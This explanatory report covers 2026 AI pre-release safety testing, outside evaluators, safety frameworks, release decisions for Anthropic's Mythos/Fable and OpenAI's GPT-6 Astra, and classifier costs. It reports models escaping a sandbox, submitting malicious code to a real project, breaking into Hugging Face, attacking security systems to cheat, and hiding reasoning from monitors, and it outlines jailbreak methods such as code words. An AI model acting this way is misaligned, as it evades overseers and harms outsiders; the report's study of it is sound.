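# How safety shapes AI releases and the market for outside safety vendors

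## Who tests AI models before release, and why developers buy help

AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it misleads its users, and how easily a determined person can get around its safety training. The results affect whether the developer releases the model, in what form and to whom. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but they also depend on outsiders. Some of these are vendors, companies that developers pay for safety data, testing or tools. Others, such as government institutes and some nonprofit evaluators, take no payment from the companies whose models they test.

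### From training to monitoring

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic documented at length in September 2026, illustrates the steps. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's description of the model and the tests it ran, this collection combined public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Outsiders supply only data at this stage, if anything.

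Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant, and most safety training happens in this step. The developer shows the model examples of good and bad conduct and rewards the good. This step relies heavily on outside labour. Anthropic uses crowd workers, engaged through data-work platforms, for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In preference selection, a worker picks the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer workers prefer.

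During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and tests them. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or restricting who may use it. One variant, the "helpful-only" version, has no safeguards, so testing it shows what the model could do if they all failed. Tests on the finished version show what an ordinary user would encounter. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. It also gave outside evaluators different versions of the model and says their input contributes to its launch decisions.

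One of those evaluators was METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI systems. It assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR had 10 business days of access and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had reached a similar view, but METR's finding supports that view less than it seems to, because so much of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR also said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Another outside partner found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read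 files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Anthropic released the model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, went to vetted individuals and organisations. Part of the difference is in the classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same two-version arrangement for the next model.

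Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. Anthropic updates its classifiers and usage policy based on what it sees in practice, and accepts reports of security flaws from outsiders. OpenAI looks for unintended behaviour in all traffic where customers' copies of its GPT-6 Astra model use tools, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost". Vendors also sell monitoring software, which is mostly useful to businesses that build on another company's model.

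### Where the requirements come from

Developers have to satisfy governments, customers and their own policies. The most important policy is the safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer whose model crosses a threshold applies protective measures, evaluates whether they work, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

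Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI first tested the model without its production safeguards to see the extent of its ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous model had scored 78.5%.

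The developer writes these thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, which gives it a good deal of discretion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model fell short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have counted as reaching it.

The law limits developers' discretion somewhat. Anthropic has a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. It uses outside evaluators under that framework, so legal duties already add to demand for outside testing. The European code calls for such evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't settle what that means. Governments can also intervene in a particular release. Anthropic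 restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

There is less evidence on how customers affect safety testing. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes names trust and accuracy among the hurdles Anthropic must clear to keep people using its products. Anthropic is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and corporate buyers can ask to see the certificate. Neither fact shows how often a customer's demand has changed a safety test.

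### Who supplies the help

Developers use outside assessors for several reasons. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) mentions that they can add capacity where a developer's own staff fall short, and that assessors who use different methods and choose their own tests may find that a reassuring result does not hold up. OpenAI also cites public trust. It summarizes outside assessments in its system cards and supports assessors in publishing more, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Suppliers differ because these needs are fairly different.

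- Data vendors provide the examples, labels and attack prompts that developers use to train and test safe behaviour. Surge AI is a for-profit seller of labelled data, with revenue above $1 billion in 2024. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that Google and OpenAI were clients.
- Red-teaming vendors attack a model deliberately to find ways of making it misbehave. Gray Swan, a company that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded, sells this service. In Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a marketing page, the company offers hand-picked attackers, reproducible transcripts, judgments of severity and the raw data from each attempt.
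- Makers of filters and monitoring tools sell software that guards a model while people use it. Gray Swan is in this business too: Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises "runtime AI security" to developers and other businesses.
- Independent evaluators assess a developer's models or practices and report their own conclusions. Some are embedded, which means that they work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. METR lives on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free model access. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.
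- Government testers are public bodies. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Some of these testers fund or work with one another. UK AISI is among METR's funders. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a project in which CAISI worked with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers on data from a public red-teaming competition. Entrants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and websites.

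### Why safety is hard to buy

Suppose a landlord hires an electrician to check the wiring in a block of flats. The landlord cannot tell a careful inspection from a hasty one, because the wires run behind plaster and both inspections produce the same certificate. If a poor inspection leads to a fire, much of the harm falls on tenants and neighbours, who had no say in choosing the electrician. Economists call such harm to people outside a bargain an externality. The electrician may also hope for work on the landlord's other buildings, which is a reason to pass wiring that ought to fail. A private interest that conflicts with the honest judgment a job requires is called a conflict of interest.

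If a developer hires a red team and it finds no serious way past the safeguards, the developer can't tell from the report whether the safeguards are strong or the team is weak. Anthropic was suitably careful in describing Fable 5.1, saying it had "not found evidence" of a jailbreak (a technique for defeating safeguards) of critical severity.

High scores can be just as hard to interpret. METR was impressed by Mythos 5.1's result on one AI research task but thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for such tasks. In Anthropic's own test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it could not distinguish between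 strong models. Buyers comparing vendors' tests will also struggle to interpret scores if the developer running a test cannot.

The externality also arises in practice. In a UK AISI test in 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had no part in the arrangement. eWeek reported that a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, but the maintainer had still been exposed to the risk. A developer that counts only its own losses will tend to spend less on safety than such outsiders would want. Legal liability and damage to its reputation make the developer bear some of the losses it causes others, though probably not all.

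The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to bring in a third party, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that having fewer conflicts makes the result more credible. But outsiders can have conflicts too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many experts in the field hold shares in the companies concerned. It recommends safeguards that are standard in finance and information security: public registers of interests, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. Those limits would make it harder for a firm to audit a developer while also selling it attacks and defences.

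Buyers also worry about a supplier's ties to their competitors. After Meta's $14.3 billion deal with the data-labelling company Scale AI, OpenAI and Google reportedly switched to Surge AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they feared that staying with Scale could expose their research to a competitor.

### From GPT-4 to routine outside testing

Outside testing of a major model first drew wide attention with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In August 2022, OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, and asked them to probe the model and try to break it. OpenAI conceded in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its choice of testers had introduced biases and that the testing was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". METR, then called ARC Evals, also examined GPT-4 before release, and did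 the same for Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023.

In 2024 critics pointed out that special access for outside evaluators was not yet normal, though many people in AI safety had assumed it was. METR seemed to have had none since Claude 2, and other evaluators had little. Google DeepMind was a partial exception, giving outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and letting them turn down its safety filters. The critics also objected to developers treating red teaming as a substitute for evaluation. By their rough estimate, a red-teaming expert might spend ten hours with a model, while an evaluation team brings tests that took some 10,000 hours to build. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff. Government testing was just getting started, and UK AISI reported that it had run several pre-release tests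 and begun joint work with its American counterpart.

The leading developers now have outsiders test their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's red team as outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks and included a version without safety training. METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's newest model, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text. METR's evaluators saw far more internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

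Outside testers often get little time with a model before release. The blogger miclchen records in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight days with Opus 4.5 that November and three working days with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Testers can also lose access from one version to the next. UK AISI tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before that model's release in September 2026. The system card for Mythos 5.2, published two months later, includes a section on UK AISI's testing.

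## How safety findings change a release

A developer's leaders decide on a release using both test results and their own judgment. They compare the results with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, judge whether the safeguards are good enough for so capable a model, and then choose who may use it and in what form. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back parts of their strongest models after going through these steps. For eighteen days in June, the US government made the release decision instead of Anthropic.

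### From threshold to decision

The leading developers' frameworks cover different sets of dangers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, for example by interfering with how a company trains their successors. The fourth covers automated research. Models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also applies if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

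Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although the company's restrictions on Mythos are mostly about hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does have one. It covers biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two levels for each. OpenAI defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model as one that could open up new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

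A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach, but has since promised to revise it.

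Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests, then analyzes the model more broadly, and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies, an internal body must approve a safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the April version as an improvement but criticizes its "limited external accountability".

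Mowshowitz's complaint that outsiders cannot tell what result would count also applies to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Its policy instead calls for a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. Although this makes the standard unclear to outsiders, it lets Anthropic use better tests as they appear.

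At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Once the developer has judged its safeguards, it has roughly five options.

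| Option | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone, with ordinary safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers blocking cyber requests |
| Restricted public version | Anyone, but with some abilities blocked | Claude Fable 5 |
| Staged release | Selected users first, or only selected users | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The research version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
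| Withdrawal | Nobody outside, at least for a time | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

Developers can combine these, and the strongest models of 2026 mostly reached the public through some combination.

### One model, two products

The most prominent case of a developer holding back a model on safety grounds is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not make generally available. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes that decision to the "large increase in capabilities" over its previous best model. It gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required the restriction.

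Anthropic hoped to offer Mythos-level ability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company went from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, built on the same model, for Glasswing partners.

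According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

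Several findings supported the public release. When testers made no attempt to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. External red teams had not found one for long tasks either, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window, which somewhat weakens the case for release. Anthropic responded that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they use one on a large scale.

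A biology test changed the product more directly. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. The Mythos-class models, which had no specific training for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain this was enough. It therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, accepting "overly broad safeguards" to release the model sooner.

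Anthropic loosened the classifiers in September, after customers complained about refusals.

### The June suspension

The first public version of Fable 5 was available for three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to both new models on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. It also noted Anthropic's complaint that the government had not given the company detailed written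 support for its position.

Nobody seems to dispute that the technique worked, but there was disagreement over how much it mattered. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If these findings are right, the jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing they couldn't already get easily.

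Anthropic also said that its safeguards had been blocking such harmless work to leave a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to stop some requests that are probably benign, so that someone who gets slightly past them still does not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic said the Amazon technique had gone into this margin but not beyond it.

This argument is reasonable, and the comparison with weaker models is the right test. But Anthropic was assessing a flaw in its own product while it could not sell that product, and the government did not publish a detailed opposing case. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this would be stronger evidence if it came from CAISI itself.

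Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. CyberScoop reported that this followed weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives the same sequence of events but relies on Anthropic's account of how well the classifier works.

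As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and to the safeguards around them, along with staff and computing power to help with the work. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
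- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. If there had been an agreed scale in June, Anthropic and the government would at least have been arguing about the same thing.

### Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI followed its written framework more closely with GPT-6 Astra than Anthropic followed its own with Mythos. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In response, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through tools.

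OpenAI had already become more cautious after an accident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The extra monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

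By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was not conclusive, because the test uses well-known software flaws that the model might have seen during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening a single file in the browser let the attack run commands on the underlying computer.

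OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards could prevent harm from such a model, whether a malicious user misused it or it acted on its own. In tests using known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

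These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what result would have been too low. At a 91.5% refusal rate, about one jailbreak attempt in twelve still gets past the model's own training, and the classifiers and account checks have to catch it. OpenAI judged that these safeguards together were sufficient.

Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing. OpenAI still released the model, on the grounds that it had mostly done this under instruction and broke safety restrictions less often overall. Both reasons are relevant, but it is hard to be sure how often a model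 misbehaves if it has also become better at hiding it.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers got its strongest hacking abilities, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The longer restriction therefore applied only to hacking. Anthropic had released Fable and Mythos in a similar way.

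### Other reasons to hold a model back

Both companies say they restricted these models for safety. They could also have been short of computing power, looking for publicity or responding to the government, and some evidence supports each of these explanations.

A shortage of computing power does not explain the split between Fable and Mythos. The two products run on the same model at the same price, so Anthropic would save very little computing power by blocking the public's hacking questions while answering almost everything else. Limited capacity did clearly affect how much customers could use Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic planned to include the model in its subscription plans for only two weeks, and to restore it "when sufficient capacity allows". When the model came back in July, subscribers could spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on it, and only for the first week. A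 shortage is a more plausible reason for the restrictions on Mythos Preview in April. That model cost more than twice as much to use and had no public version, and Anthropic has published nothing that rules out a shortage as a contributing cause.

Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival developer OpenAI, called the restricted release of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Machine Herald (2026). Altman then announced that OpenAI would offer its own GPT-5.5-Cyber only "to critical cyber defenders". A restricted launch does advertise a model's power, whatever the motive, but publicity is a less plausible reason for halting a large training run.

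In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure both regulators about risk and investors about growth. In the same week, OpenAI emphasised caution and Anthropic emphasised that its new models would interrupt customers less often. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a developer to tighten or loosen its safeguards, depending on whom it most needs to please.

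Government pressure is the best-documented reason for changing a release, since a government order plainly caused the June suspension. Anthropic was also expanding access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". The pressure still originated in a safety finding, which officials appear to have taken more seriously than the company did. There is no public record of a comparable order behind the April restriction on Mythos Preview or OpenAI's slowdown in August.

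Safety findings seem to best explain which abilities the companies restricted. The companies blocked or limited hacking and, in Anthropic's case, biology, the areas where tests had shown dangerous ability. Computing capacity, customers and the government better explain when each product came out and how many people could use it.

### A hypothetical delay

A simple calculation shows why a developer might take a safety finding seriously and still not wait. All the figures here are invented.

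Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 million a day, so two more weeks of testing would cost $700 million in sales. Suppose also that releasing the model today carries a 5% chance of a $20 billion loss, and that the extra testing would cut this chance to 1%. The testing would then reduce the expected loss from $1 billion to $200 million. That saves $800 million, which is $100 million more than the lost sales.

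Now suppose the developer would bear only half of the loss, because the rest falls on strangers who have no practical way to recover it. Testing still prevents $800 million of expected harm, but the developer saves only $400 million. Since the delay costs $700 million, the developer is $300 million better off releasing at once. In this example, waiting makes financial sense only if the developer bears at least seven-eighths of the loss.

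Suppose the developer can immediately earn $30 million a day from a restricted version, and that this version protects people as well as a delay would while testing continues. The developer then loses only the remaining $20 million a day, so the cost over two weeks is 14 × $20 million = $280 million.

| Choice | Cost to the developer | Net result if it bears the whole loss | Net result if it bears half |
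|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for two weeks | $700 million | $100 million gain | $300 million loss |
| Sell a restricted version for two weeks | $280 million | $520 million gain | $120 million gain |

The restricted version is worthwhile even for the developer that ignores half of the harm. This may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have preferred to block particular abilities rather than keep whole models off the market for long.

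The example depends heavily on its assumptions. The delay costs much less than $700 million if customers wait two weeks and then buy, and more if they sign up with a competitor and stay there. Nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe to within a few percentage points, so a developer that wants to release can usually find an estimate that allows it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and this rule was meant to hold whatever the result of such a calculation. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

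Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

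Suppose the hypothetical delay cuts the chance of a $20 billion loss from the developer's own model by four percentage points, but sends customers to a rival and raises the chance of the same loss there by one point. The net reduction of three points is worth $600 million, less than the $700 million cost of waiting. The delay would then not be worth its cost even to a developer that counted all the harm. So Anthropic's reasoning is sound if rivals are careless enough and customers move quickly enough. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August suggests that at least one rival will sometimes stop.

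Anthropic kept some conditional promises. If it has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, provided there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, so these promises are much weaker than the old one.

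Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate. It restricted Mythos Preview about six weeks after dropping the old commitment, so the change did not end voluntary restraint. But outsiders can rely on that restraint less, because Anthropic's policy now allows it to go ahead with a dangerous model as long as it explains its reasoning.

The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* contends that Anthropic missed its own deadline for explaining how Mythos Preview changed the company's assessment of the risks.

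### Doubts among staff

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by November, many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and some doubted that any safeguards would be good enough for the next ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models far more powerful than anything on sale, and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

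It is hard to know how widespread these views are, because the sources are anonymous and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. Among their technical worries, the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for their monitors. OpenAI had already published test results showing a milder form of this in Astra.

OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

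A model can cause harm even when only its developer uses it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. An internal model may also work on the company's own code and research, where sabotage could do the most damage. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than those it has already analysed in public. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop using the model in the meantime.

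## What safeguards cost and what they earn

Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on classifiers to keep the public from using their models' restricted abilities. A classifier's costs are fairly easy to measure, but the revenue it brings in is much harder to measure because customers who buy a well-protected model may be buying it for other reasons.

### How a classifier works

A classifier system usually checks a conversation twice. First, an input classifier scores how likely the user's request is to be dangerous. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses or hands the request to a weaker model. Otherwise the main model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer as it appears. If that score gets too high, the system cuts the answer off.

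Safeguard classifiers have three drawbacks. They are usually language models themselves, so they use computing power. They can delay responses, since the user has to wait for the checks. They also cause false refusals, meaning they block or degrade legitimate requests. A developer can reduce false refusals by raising the threshold for flagging a request, but the classifier will then miss more dangerous requests.

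*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's system. The researchers started from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate sample conversations of both kinds, then had these translated, paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the results. To limit delay, the output classifier made a new prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), so users could read an answer while the model was still writing it.

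The first prototype was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, by the researchers' estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak. The researchers then built a less strict version that used less computing and was designed to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

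*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which the output classifier could not understand without seeing the request. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

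The system splits the work into two stages to reduce the cost. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
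|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version uses far less computing than the older classifiers. The table's computing figures are relative to those classifiers, not to the model they protect. If the older design added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the final version would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers measured somewhat different systems.

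The other improvements are less certain. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design themselves, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so their new rate of 0.05% is an improvement of about a third. They also compare the new rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement but isn't a like-for-like comparison. They found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have expected one or two, so the result doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break.

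### The cost to users of Fable

The strict safeguards on Anthropic's Fable models can also make them worse at ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo said the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also noted that in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable, every successful attack ran on the older model that takes over when a safeguard is triggered. Handing requests to a weaker model may therefore also weaken security.

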